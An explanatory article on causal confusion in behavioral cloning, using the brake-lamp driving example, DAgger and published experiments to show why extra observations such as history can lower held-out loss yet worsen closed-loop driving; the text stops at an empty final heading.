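# Why giving a behavioral cloning policy more observations can make it worse

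## Behavioral cloning and the brake-light example

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to act by copying an expert. Engineers record what the expert could see at each moment and what the expert then did, and they fit a program, called a policy, that predicts the action from the observation. One way this training can fail is causal misidentification, which many researchers call causal confusion. The policy comes to rely on something other than the causes of the expert's action, and giving it more observations can then make it perform worse.

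De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace behavioral cloning to a 1964 paper by Widrow and Smith. The method is appealing because it is easy to implement and avoids most of the real-world trial and error that other ways of training a policy require, which matters a good deal when the policy drives a car.

### From recordings to a policy

In the driving example, the expert is a human driver. Several times a second, a camera records an image and a logger records the positions of the pedals and steering wheel. De Haan and colleagues write the observation at time $t$ as $X^t = [X_1^t, X_2^t, \dots, X_n^t]$, a list of $n$ numbers, and the expert's action at that time as $A^t$. The numbers may be raw pixels or quantities such as speed and distance to the car ahead. A policy $\pi$ maps $X^t$ to an action $\pi(X^t)$, and training adjusts $\pi$ until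 its outputs are close to the driver's actions.

"Close" needs a measure. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, a paper on using drivers' eye movements to train better policies, give the standard one. With $N$ recorded pairs $(X_i, A_i)$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi(X_i), A_i),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for each mismatch. For a choice from a short list (brake or don't brake) the penalty is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the policy gives less probability to the action the expert chose. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle it is usually the squared error.

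That formula rewards the policy for matching the driver's actions on the driver's own frames, regardless of how it does so. It has no term for collisions, passengers, or why the driver braked.

Engineers normally set some of the recorded drives aside and compute the same average on those. This is the held-out loss, and a low value shows that the policy has done more than memorize its training frames. For a program that labels photographs, held-out loss measures most of what matters, because the label given to one photograph does not affect the next photograph. But if a driving policy steers slightly left, its next picture comes from slightly further left. Closed-loop performance is how well a policy does when its own actions determine what it observes next, and this is what the passenger cares about. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the goal of imitation in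 terms of closed-loop performance, without reference to held-out loss: the policy, when it acts, should earn at least as much reward on average as the expert did.

A policy with a low error rate on held-out expert data can still make many mistakes when it runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that most statistical guarantees assume examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that this assumption fails when a learner's predictions affect its later inputs. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the situations the expert met. Over a run of $T$ steps, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average, because one mistake can lead it to situations the expert never met, where it makes more. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the held-out error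 rate suggests an average of 0.1 mistakes per run, but the average can be as high as 10.

That is a worst case, and plenty of cloned policies drive perfectly well. The brake light is a story about one that doesn't.

### Two networks and a dashboard

De Haan and colleagues imagine two neural networks with identical architectures learning to drive from demonstrations. Network A receives an image of the windshield and dashboard. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only B drives well on the road.

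The dashboard has an indicator lamp that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. A lit lamp and a pressed brake therefore almost always occur together in the recordings, and network A learns to brake only when the lamp is on. The lamp is an effect of braking, but a policy that treats it as the cause still predicts the driver's actions very well. Network B's input doesn't show the lamp, so it has to learn to brake from another cue in the image, which in the paper's drawing is a pedestrian in front of the car.

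Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds when a pedestrian steps out. In the first of those thirty frames, the driver's foot is going down but the lamp is still dark, because it reflects what the foot did before the frame was taken. In the other twenty-nine, the lamp is lit and the driver is braking. In the frame after the driver releases the brake, the lamp is still lit. A policy that brakes exactly when the lamp is lit is therefore wrong on two frames per stop and right on every other frame of the drive.

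Suppose network A is driving and a pedestrian steps out. The lamp is dark because nobody has braked, so the network does not brake. The lamp is therefore still dark in the next picture, and the car continues toward the pedestrian. In the recordings, the lamp rule's only serious mistake was on the frame where braking had to begin, but the later braking frames cannot occur without that first one.

The same rule can also keep a car braking when it shouldn't. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) describes a car approaching a yellow light. Its policy has learned that the previous action nearly always predicts the current one, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Researchers call this latching, which means that the policy repeats its own past action because its inputs show what that action was. Network A also latches, but the action it repeats is not braking.

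Cars A and B are an illustration that de Haan and colleagues neither built nor simulated, so there are no loss figures or crash counts for them. Their experiments used benchmark control tasks and Atari games, and added the expert's previous action to the observation as a stand-in for the brake light. In a review published by NeurIPS, one reviewer of *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) called the dashboard story "a pathological example" but thought that such behavior turns up in most settings where engineers append past states and actions to the input.

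In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine stressed that network A's failure is not ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data and then fails on fresh samples of the same kind. Network A would do fine on fresh recordings of the same driver. Nor did the larger image make training harder, since the failure occurs even when both networks reach the same training error. De Haan and colleagues also insisted that the correlation between lamp and brake is true, not spurious, and more recordings of the same driver would show it too. Later writers, including Banayeeanzade and colleagues, call such correlations spurious anyway, which will mislead a reader who takes the word to mean "an accident of too little data."

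### The vocabulary, in the car

Four terms come up constantly in the arguments over this example.

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a policy sees in training and those it sees in use, while the correct action for each input stays the same. In the recordings, each stop includes only a tenth of a second in which a pedestrian is close ahead and the lamp is dark. When network A drives, that combination lasts until the pedestrian jumps clear or the car hits them. A good driver would brake in both cases, so the correct action is the same and only the frequency of the input has changed.

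A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them occur together even if neither affects the other. In the car example, the confounder is the hazard, as *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains. The pedestrian made the driver brake a moment ago, which lit the lamp, and the same pedestrian keeps the driver braking now. Papers on this subject use the term inconsistently. De Haan and colleagues write in 2019 that the dashboard light "represents a confounder", but their earlier workshop paper called it a nuisance variable, meaning an input that correlates with the expert's action in the recordings but does not influence it. The older label fits better because the lamp does not influence the driver's braking. A confounder misleads a learner when the learner cannot observe it, but this pedestrian is visible through the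 windshield.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and so cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. The notation is $do(X)$. Imagine a mechanic who wires the brake lamp to a switch and flips it at random while the expert drives. The expert ignores it. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) puts the contrast in symbols. In ordinary recordings $P(\text{Brake}=1 \mid \text{BrakeLight}=1)$ is very high. With the mechanic at the switch,

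$$P(\text{Brake}=1 \mid do(\text{BrakeLight}=1)) = P(\text{Brake}=1),$$

which is far below one, since most of the time drivers are not braking. Behavioral cloning fits the first quantity. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy has to get the second kind right if it is to survive a change in its inputs, and that getting it right means knowing which inputs the expert acts on.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, for imitation when the learner's own actions change what it sees. It starts with ordinary cloning. Then the clone drives, the expert labels each situation the clone got into with the right action, and those labeled situations join the dataset. The engineers train a new policy on everything collected so far and repeat. This would greatly increase network A's error on the dataset. If the clone rolls toward a pedestrian for three seconds with the lamp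 dark, the expert labels all thirty frames "brake", and a rule that used to miss two frames per stop now misses thirty more. The drawback is that somebody has to let the bad clone drive, and the expert has to be available to correct it. Ross and colleagues ran one of their tests on steering in a racing video game, where a crash is harmless.

DAgger is an on-policy method, meaning it trains on situations the learner has produced, whereas behavioral cloning is off-policy and trains only on frames from the expert's demonstrations.

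### One idea with two names

The dashboard example dates from 2018, when de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine were at Berkeley. NeurIPS lists *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2018) as a spotlight at that year's workshop on causal learning, and the full paper followed at the main conference in 2019. The full paper kept "causal confusion" in its title, but its abstract, as published by the conference, uses "causal misidentification" for the same thing, and other copies of the paper switch between the two terms. "Causal confusion" has become the more popular term, and both *GABRIL* and *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) use it.

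The definition covers cases where "cloned policies fail by misidentifying the causes of expert actions". "Misidentifying" here means that the policy's output depends on the wrong inputs, not that the network deliberately tries to identify causes.

The claim that drew attention is that "access to more information can yield worse performance". The word "can" matters because the extra information is not harmful in itself. Network A sees everything B sees, so it could have ignored the dashboard, watched the road and driven as well as B. The harm comes from a training objective that scores the lamp rule at least as highly as the pedestrian rule, followed by a drive in which the lamp no longer shows what an expert did. De Haan and colleagues call the pattern a symptom that appears "in the presence of distributional shift", their term for the change in inputs between the expert's drives and the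 clone's. The workshop version was more cautious, limiting the claim to policies of fixed size trained to the same error on the same demonstrations.

Researchers have since disagreed about two questions, the first being what kind of failure this is. Spencer and colleagues argue that it is "simply another manifestation of covariate shift", made worse by feedback between a policy's decisions and its inputs, and that describing it in terms of causes is mostly inaccurate. De Haan and colleagues don't dispute that the inputs shift, but they argue that the shift does damage because the policy depends on the wrong inputs, so the solution is to find the right ones. The answer determines whether an engineer should look for the causes of the expert's actions or correct for the mismatch between the situations the expert and the learner encounter.

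The evidence is mixed on how common the problem is. De Haan and colleagues wrote that it occurs commonly in natural settings, especially when the inputs include history, meaning a record of earlier observations. But in their own tests they had added the misleading input deliberately, and the reviewer who found the dashboard example pathological also asked whether the problem arises mostly because people include previous actions in the observation. Recent work on robots is also mixed. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *BPP* that the best-performing robot policies typically see only the current observation, and that adding history often makes them worse. In their own simulated tasks, though, policies with a plain window of past images avoided the collapse that earlier papers had described, at least when trained to predict long stretches of action at a time.

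## Causes of the expert's action and effects of it

De Haan and colleagues drew a diagram of how one moment of driving leads to the next and used it to argue that a robust policy has to find the causes of the expert's action. The brake lamp is easier to place in the diagram than a speedometer or windshield wipers. The argument also proves less than it first seems to.

### The diagram

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. This one starts from the recent past, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, which is what the driver saw and did a moment ago. An arrow runs from $Z^t$ to every part of the current observation, $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$, because the present view depends on where the car was and how the driver moved it. Only some of those parts affect the driver's next action, $A^t$, so the diagram has an arrow to $A^t$ from the pedestrian but not from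 the lamp.

The parts with an arrow into $A^t$ are the causes of the expert's action, and de Haan and colleagues call the others nuisance variables. A nuisance variable can still correlate with the action because both result from the same past events. For example, the same pedestrian causes both the lit lamp and the continued braking.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, give the rule that turns such a picture into probabilities: multiply together the probability of each variable given its direct causes. If the past reaches the driver's action only through the current observation, then

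$$p(z, x, a) = p(z)\,\Big[\prod_i p(x_i \mid z)\Big]\; p(a \mid x_C),$$

where $x_C$ stands for the causes. An intervention that sets the whole observation from outside removes the factors in the square brackets, since the past no longer determines what the driver sees. Summing over $z$ leaves

$$p(a \mid do(x)) = p(a \mid x_C).$$

The nuisance variables have dropped out, which is why the mechanic's switch made no difference to the driver.

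The variables that drop out depend on the expert. Spencer and colleagues note that dependence on past actions is often essential for smoothness or for hysteresis, the tendency to stay in the current state until there is a clear reason to leave it. If a driver keeps a foot on the brake partly because it is already there, the previous action is a cause of the current one, and the causal graph has an arrow directly from $A^{t-1}$ to $A^t$. A policy with no record of the previous action would copy that driver less well.

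### Why the last action predicts the next one

The lamp in frame $t$ shows the previous action, $A^{t-1}$, which helps predict $A^t$ only because drivers rarely change what they are doing from one frame to the next. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) gives this repetition as the reason a cloned agent that sees its previous action learns to copy it.

How well the lamp predicts depends on the time step. If each stop lasts $L$ steps, the lamp is lit for the last $L-1$ of them and for one step after, so

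$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{lamp lit}) = \frac{L-1}{L}.$$

If a stop lasts three seconds and the policy makes ten decisions per second, the driver is braking in 29 of the 30 frames in which the brake lamp is lit, or 97%. At one decision per second, the fraction would be 2/3. At one decision every three seconds it would be zero, and a lit lamp would mean that the driver was about to release the pedal. A higher frame rate makes the lamp a better predictor of the driver's next action, even though the causal relationships are the same in all three cases.

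### Five inputs

The definition is harder to apply to the rest of the car. In the table, the driver's actions are only steering and using the pedals.

| Input | Do the driver's past actions affect it? | Does it affect the driver's next action? |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard brake lamp | Yes | No |
| Speedometer | Yes | Yes |
| Brake lights of the car ahead | Hardly | Yes |
| Windshield wipers | No | No, but rain affects both |
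| The car's own bonnet | No | The recordings can't show it |

The dashboard lamp is purely an effect of the expert's action. Adding it to the observations can hurt the policy the same way it hurt network A, whose own output controlled the lamp.

The speedometer reading is an effect of the driver's earlier accelerating and braking, and a cause of what the driver does next. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in a driving simulator on a camera image plus the car's speed. They explain that without the speed, a model cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. Their expert was a program that held 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed to about 15 km/h in turns, which is hard to do without a speed reading.

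Even so, using speed as an input made it hard for the policy to set off again after stopping at red lights. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays stationary in the next frame, so the policy learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. An engineer who kept only the true causes as inputs would still have this problem, because speed is one of them and the policy learned the wrong rule for using it.

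In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) give a second reason such inputs can hurt a policy. Each extra input spreads the same recordings over more combinations of values, so the policy more often encounters a combination it has hardly seen. They still include the speed and previous commands because in principle these make driving smoother, and they add random noise to those values during training to cover more combinations.

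The brake lights of the car ahead help cause the actions of any human driver who watches them. The driver's own pedals barely affect them, so they give the policy information without revealing its own last action. This makes them the safest of the five observations to add, at least when the expert is human. Codevilla and colleagues' expert was a program that had the exact positions of all other vehicles and stopped when the car ahead came within 5 metres. By that description, it did not need brake lights. For a policy cloned from it, they are a nuisance variable, because they come on when the car ahead slows, and that slowing also closes the gap that makes the program stop. A clone that braked only for the lights would drive into a parked car, whose brake lights are off.

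Rain makes a driver slow down and switch on the wipers, so the wipers are neither a cause nor an effect of the slow driving. They count as a nuisance variable because a driver whose wipers came on by themselves on a dry day would keep roughly the same speed. But a cloned policy that doesn't operate the wipers can't change how they relate to rain. It will slow down in the rain as the driver did, and observing the wipers may improve its driving if the camera detects rain poorly.

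Adding variables that only correlate with the expert's action hurts when something breaks the correlation. For example, a policy that has learned to slow down when the wipers are on will also slow down when somebody washes the windshield on a dry motorway. The correlation also breaks if engineers move the policy to a car whose wipers are outside the camera's view. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* includes a test of this second kind, called "state nuisance", in which an added variable correlates with high reward in training and is absent at test time. It distinguishes this from "action nuisance", where the added variable is the previous action. The distinction is useful because only the action nuisance depends on what the policy does.

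The bonnet never changes, so it can't correlate with anything, and the policy can't use it as a shortcut. But suppose the policy's output is $wx + vc + b$, where $c$ is the bonnet's constant brightness. Training fixes only the sum $vc + b$, so $v$ could take almost any value. If the bonnet is repainted and its brightness becomes $c'$, the output changes by $v(c' - c)$. An input that was harmless in this car could therefore cause errors in another. We also can't tell from the recordings whether the driver would respond to a changed bonnet, because the bonnet never changes in them.

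### The argument for finding causes

De Haan and colleagues argue for causes in four steps.

1. A distributional shift alters how the expert's action relates to nuisance variables, but not how it relates to its causes.
2. Any shift in $X^t$ can be modelled as an intervention on $X^t$.
3. A policy that matches the expert's $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$ is therefore robust to such shifts.
4. Only a policy that relies solely on the true causes can match it.

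The paper calls matching $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$ "sufficient" for a robust policy, though people often take it to be necessary. A policy that matches the expert under every intervention won't fail under any shift of this kind, but this leaves open whether a weaker match would be enough. Spencer and colleagues object that the interventional and ordinary probabilities are the same here anyway, because the learner observes all the confounders.

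Proposition 1, in the paper's appendix, makes the last step precise. It considers a family of diagrams that all have the shape described above and differ only in which parts of the observation have arrows into the action. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ such diagrams. Call the expert's diagram $G^*$ and the learner's $\hat G$. If the learner's model is faithful, and if

$$p_{G^*}(A \mid do(X)) = p_{\hat G}(A \mid do(X)) \quad \text{for all } X \text{ and } A,$$

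then $G^* = \hat G$.

A model is faithful when every conditional independence in its probabilities also appears in its diagram. This rules out models in which a cause and its effect are independent by coincidence. Suppose a driver brakes when exactly one of two warning lights is on, and each light is on half the time regardless of the other. Both lights cause braking, so the diagram has an arrow from each. But the driver brakes half the time whether a given light is on or off, so braking is independent of each light alone and the model isn't faithful. Faithfulness also rules out arrows from variables that have no effect. Without it, a learner could match the expert perfectly with a diagram that includes an arrow from the lamp, by giving the lamp no weight.

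The proof is short. Set the whole observation from outside, which deletes the arrows from the past into $X$, and write $G_{\bar X}$ for the diagram that remains. For each diagram, list the parts of the observation that are now independent of the action:

$$I_G = \{\, i : X_i \perp A \text{ in } G_{\bar X} \,\}.$$

The expert and the learner give the same probabilities under intervention, so the same parts are independent of the action in both. By faithfulness, the two lists of independent parts are then equal, $I_{G^*} = I_{\hat G}$. With the past cut off, only an arrow from $X_i$ to $A$ can connect them, so each list contains exactly the parts with no arrow into $A$. Two diagrams in this family with the same list therefore have the same arrows and are identical.

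The converse of the proposition is false. A policy with the inertia problem uses speed, as its expert does, so it can have the correct causal diagram and still get $p(A \mid do(X))$ wrong for a stationary car at a green light.

It also doesn't help to infer the diagram from the recordings, where faithfulness easily fails. In this diagram, a cause should carry information about the action beyond what the past $Z^t$ gives. De Haan and colleagues measured this for MountainCar, a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, with the previous action added as a nuisance. Taken alone, the two causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance shared 0.654. Given the past, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the causes and 0.027 for the nuisance. All three now look like nuisances, and the real one has the highest score.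 When the past fully determines a variable, its current value adds no information, even if the expert acts on it. De Haan and colleagues concluded that finding the diagram requires intervention.

### Shifts that are not interventions

Interventions do not naturally represent every distribution shift. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) counts many changes as interventions, including moved objects in an image, added noise and masked inputs. It also names two kinds of shift that don't fit naturally: a change in which variables exist, and selection bias.

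Driving data can have selection bias because engineers choose which recordings to keep. Codevilla and colleagues collected more than 400 hours of simulated driving and kept 100 after removing simulation failures, duplicates and edge cases. If an engineer deleted every drive with an emergency stop, the remaining recordings would show fewer hard stops for the same pedestrian at the same distance. The filter would change the relation between the action and its causes, which de Haan and colleagues treat as fixed in their argument.

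A more modest approach is to treat interventions as a modelling choice. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) do this in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, requiring only that the causal model reproduce the training data and generate the test conditions of interest. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that plan with incomplete information. It represents each shift as an intervention, and the agent keeps a joint estimate of the state of the world and which shift has occurred.

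### Relying on a nuisance variable can be harmless

The claim that causes keep their relation to the action is well supported. Christiansen and colleagues call it well known that the distribution of a response given its direct causes stays the same under interventions on the other variables. The action's relation to nuisance variables changes only if the shift affects those variables.

When a cloned policy drives, it chooses $A^{t-1}$, and the car's wiring and the street determine the rest of $X^t$. The lamp stays wired to the pedal, so although $do(X)$ covers the case where the lamp is lit and nobody braked a moment before, that case will not occur on the road unless the wiring fails. The policy's own driving produces only some of the possible shifts, and the policy needs to handle only those it encounters.

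A policy might assign braking a probability of 0.99 when there is a pedestrian and the lamp is lit, and 0.9 when there is a pedestrian and the lamp is dark. With no pedestrian, it might assign 0.1 when the lamp is lit and 0.01 when it is dark. If the policy always takes the more probable action, it brakes only for pedestrians. Its probabilities depend on the lamp, so they don't match $p(A \mid do(X))$ for an expert who ignores the lamp, but the policy still drives well.

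Including a nuisance variable can sometimes improve prediction. In *Anchor regression*, a paper on prediction under changing conditions, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) show that in a linear model the causal coefficients give the smallest worst-case error when interventions can be arbitrarily strong. They add that "perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large", and that under milder ones a purely causal predictor can do worse than one that also uses correlates.

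The wipers show how the trade-off works. Let the driver's slowing be $Y = X_1 + R$, where $X_1$ is the effect of traffic, which the camera sees, and $R$ is the effect of rain, which it doesn't. Let $R$ have variance 1, and let the wiper speed be $W = R + \eta$, with independent noise $\eta$ of variance 0.25. A policy that uses only traffic has a mean squared error of 1. The best linear policy that also uses the wipers predicts $X_1 + 0.8W$ and has an error of 0.2. If somebody now runs the wipers faster than the rain calls for, by an amount $\delta$, the error becomes

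$$0.2 + 0.64\,\delta^2.$$

The policy that observes the wipers remains better until $\delta$ passes about 1.1. After that, its error grows without limit, while the other policy's error stays at 1. The better choice depends on how often people meddle with the wipers.

Evidence from ordinary prediction supports the same conclusion. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models on 16 tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. On every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the domains where they were trained and in new ones. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replied that several causal features had changed their relation to the target between domains, while some non-causal features had kept theirs.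 On that reading, the assumptions behind causal generalization failed in these datasets, so the tests don't show how well causal features perform when those assumptions hold.

The advantage of using every feature probably carries over to the wipers but not to the lamp, because the policy's actions affect the lamp, and no model in these tests influenced its inputs.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that stays close to the best achievable score under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever generates its data. The closer its score is to the best, the more accurate the model. The set of shifts is very large, because it includes every mixture of interventions that alter single variables in the environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment on which its score depends, which is true of labeling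 photographs but not of driving.

### Causes with values nobody recorded

A policy that uses only true causes of the expert's action and fits the recordings exactly can still fail when a cause takes a value that isn't in the recordings. Christiansen and colleagues show that when interventions push inputs beyond the range of the training data, predicting well requires strong assumptions about the function's shape, for example that it continues in a straight line.

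A clone can have the right causal diagram and a rule that is correct at every distance in its data, and still fail at other distances. Codevilla and colleagues' expert reduced its speed in proportion to the distance of a pedestrian between 15 and 5 metres away, and braked to a full stop for anyone nearer. Suppose the proportional rule starts from 35 km/h at 15 metres, and no recording includes a pedestrian nearer than 5 metres. A clone that extends the rule will approach a pedestrian 3 metres away at 7 km/h, where the expert would have stopped. Codevilla and colleagues added noise to the expert's controls partly to record more varied situations.

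### Images do not come in separate variables

The diagram has separate points for the pedestrian and the lamp. But a camera supplies pixels, so de Haan and colleagues assume at first that the pixels have already been sorted into separate factors, which they call a disentangled representation.

Without that, the definition of a nuisance variable stops working. Let $p$ stand for the pedestrian and $l$ for the lamp, and suppose the policy receives only the mixtures

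$$u = \frac{p + l}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{p - l}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The driver responds to $p = (u + v)/\sqrt 2$, so the correct causal diagram has arrows from both $u$ and $v$ into the action, and neither can be excluded as a nuisance variable. The policy can still recover the lamp as $(u - v)/\sqrt 2$ and rely on it.

In MountainCar, De Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to the three numbers in the observation. With the rotation, the reward earned by their method for finding the causes fell from −137 to −145 when it learned from trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it learned by querying the expert. For the Atari games, they trained a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a training objective that encourages each number to capture a different feature.

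*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) disputes that disentanglement is necessary and draws its arrows directly from the dimensions of the observation to the action. That is reasonable where each dimension already measures one thing, such as the angle of a joint. But if the dimensions are $u$ and $v$, removing either arrow would prevent the policy from detecting the pedestrian, and keeping both would still let it detect the lamp.

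## Why held-out loss improves while driving gets worse

A rule that braked exactly when a pedestrian was in the road would copy the driver without error, while the lamp rule gets two frames wrong at every stop. Training should therefore favor the pedestrian rule if the network can detect pedestrians reliably. But a person stepping out from behind a van is much harder to detect in an image than a lit lamp. A small model with made-up numbers shows how reliable pedestrian detection has to be, and how the policy drives when detection is less reliable than that.

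### A light and an imperfect camera

Suppose a pedestrian is present half the time and appears or disappears with probability 0.02 per frame, so each pedestrian stays for 50 frames on average. The expert sees perfectly and brakes exactly when a pedestrian is present. The light shows the previous action. The learner's camera correctly detects whether a pedestrian is present 95% of the time, with independent errors, and the policy outputs whichever action is more probable given its current inputs. The car's actions don't affect the pedestrian.

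With the camera alone, the policy brakes when the camera detects a pedestrian. It is wrong on 5% of recorded frames, and its error rate is the same on the road because its braking doesn't affect the camera's errors.

Now add the light, and take 10,000 recorded frames. The light is off in 5,000 of them. In 100 of those, a pedestrian has just appeared, and the camera reports 95. In the other 4,900 nobody is there, but the camera reports a pedestrian in 245. So when the light is off and the camera reports a pedestrian, the odds that the expert is braking are

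$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\frac{95}{245}\approx 0.39,$$

and the better guess is not to brake. By symmetry, when the light is on and the camera reports nobody, the better guess is to keep braking. In the remaining cases the two inputs agree. The best predictor therefore follows the light every time and ignores the camera. On the recordings it errs only when a pedestrian arrives or leaves, which is 2% of frames.

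When the policy drives, the light shows the policy's own previous action. If the light is off at the start, the policy doesn't brake, so the light stays off and the policy never brakes. It is then wrong whenever a pedestrian is present, which is in 50% of frames. If the light is on at the start, the car never moves, and the policy is wrong in the other 50%.

More recordings would not help, because no policy that outputs an action from these two inputs can make fewer errors on the expert's frames. A better camera would. If the camera is right with probability $q$ and the expert's action stays the same from one frame to the next with probability $r$, the policy brakes for a reported pedestrian with the light off when

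$$\frac{1-r}{r}\times\frac{q}{1-q}>1, \quad\text{that is, when } q>r.$$

Here $r$ is 0.98. If the camera is 98.1% accurate, the policy follows the camera and errs on 1.9% of frames, both in the recordings and on the road. If the camera is 97.9% accurate, the policy follows the light instead. It then errs on 2% of recorded frames, but on the road it never brakes and errs on 50% of frames. The two policies' held-out error rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

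A lower decision rate would also favor the camera. If the policy decided on every third frame, and the light showed its last decision, $r$ would fall to 0.942, which is low enough to favor even the original camera.

A policy that samples its action, instead of always taking the more probable one, latches less. With the light off and a pedestrian reported, it brakes 28% of the time. It usually starts braking within a few frames of a pedestrian's arrival, and the light then helps it to continue. Working through all the cases gives these error rates:

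| Inputs | How the policy picks its action | All recorded frames | Recorded frames where braking begins | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | More probable | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Camera and light | More probable | 2% | 100% | 50% |
| Camera | Sampled | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Camera and light | Sampled | 2.9% | 73% | 9.5% |

Sampling prevents the severe failure. Adding the light then cuts the sampled policy's error on recordings by more than two thirds, but leaves its error on the road unchanged.

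### The frames that count

Held-out loss is an average over the situations that the expert met. If $e(x)$ is a policy's error rate in situation $x$, and $d(x)$ is how often that situation occurs, then

$$\text{error}=\sum_x d(x)\,e(x).$$

Held-out loss uses $d$ from the expert's driving, but the loss that matters to a passenger uses $d$ from the policy's own driving. In the example, the policy that follows the light errs whenever a pedestrian is present and the light is off. That situation makes up 1% of the recordings but 50% of the policy's own drive. This fifty-fold increase is the density ratio in theoretical error bounds.

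In the recordings, the light always shows the expert's last action, so it indicates the correct action on 49 of the 50 braking frames in an average stop. When the policy drives, it misses the first braking frame, so, like network A, it never reaches the other 49.

Cross-entropy is no better than the error rate at revealing the problem. For the best predictor, it is 0.199 with the camera alone, 0.098 with the light alone, and 0.048 with both, so the camera still contributes a good deal. When the light is off, a reported pedestrian raises the predicted probability of braking from 0.1% to 28%. An engineer who tested whether the network responds to pedestrians would find that it does, but never strongly enough to brake.

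### Adding history in Grand Theft Auto V

A published driving experiment shows the same pattern, with an input the researchers had good reason to include. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wang, Devin and colleagues trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Their software detected vehicles and pedestrians in a dashboard-camera image and redrew them as an overhead map, and the policy received both the image and the map. In some versions, the map also included the car's own recent positions.

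The expert was the game's built-in navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million training frames from 1,000 random routes. The policy learned to choose among nine actions: left, straight or right, each at fast, slow or stop. The researchers then let the policies drive at two highway locations and six urban intersections absent from the training data, with ten runs of about ten minutes at each. If the car stayed stuck for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

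They tried two orientations of the overhead picture, one that turned with the car and one with north always at the top:

| Orientation | History | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Turns with car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
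| North up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

In both orientations, history improved the held-out loss but made every measure of driving worse. When the picture turned with the car, collisions nearly doubled and the distance between interventions nearly halved. De Haan and colleagues reprinted those results in 2019 but left out the north-up results, which are stronger evidence.

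The paper calls the loss "perplexity", but perplexity cannot be below 1, so the numbers must be average negative log-likelihoods, which is also how Wang and colleagues describe the calculation. Assuming natural logarithms, the policy with history typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 43%, compared with 37% without it. The driving columns are also hard to reconcile. A rate of 2.94 interventions per 100 m is one every 34 m, while the distance column lists about 145, presumably in metres. Averaging over separate runs could produce this gap if the car barely moved in some of them. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

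Wang and colleagues attributed the result to behavioral cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data distribution, while de Haan and colleagues took it as strong evidence that causal misidentification is prevalent in realistic settings. The second explanation is plausible because a trail of the car's recent positions reveals its speed and turning, and therefore its last action. But neither paper tested whether the policy was repeating that action, for instance by altering the trail while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

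In the same experiment, policies whose overhead picture included a road map also drove shorter distances between interventions, 218.94 compared with 268.95 in the orientation that turned with the car. A road map is not an effect of the driver's actions, and held-out loss with the map was slightly worse, at 1.010, so the map seems simply to have made learning harder. Some of the damage from history could have come about in the same way, but harder learning can't explain why history made the policy better at predicting the expert.

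The policies with history drove badly even though the expert's data contained some recoveries from mistakes. Wang and colleagues disturbed the expert's controls every 30 seconds and deleted the disturbed frames, so that the policies would learn from the correction and not from the error.

De Haan and colleagues found the same reversal in the Atari game Pong, where adding the previous action to the screen lowered both the validation loss and the policy's score.

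### How well offline error predicts driving

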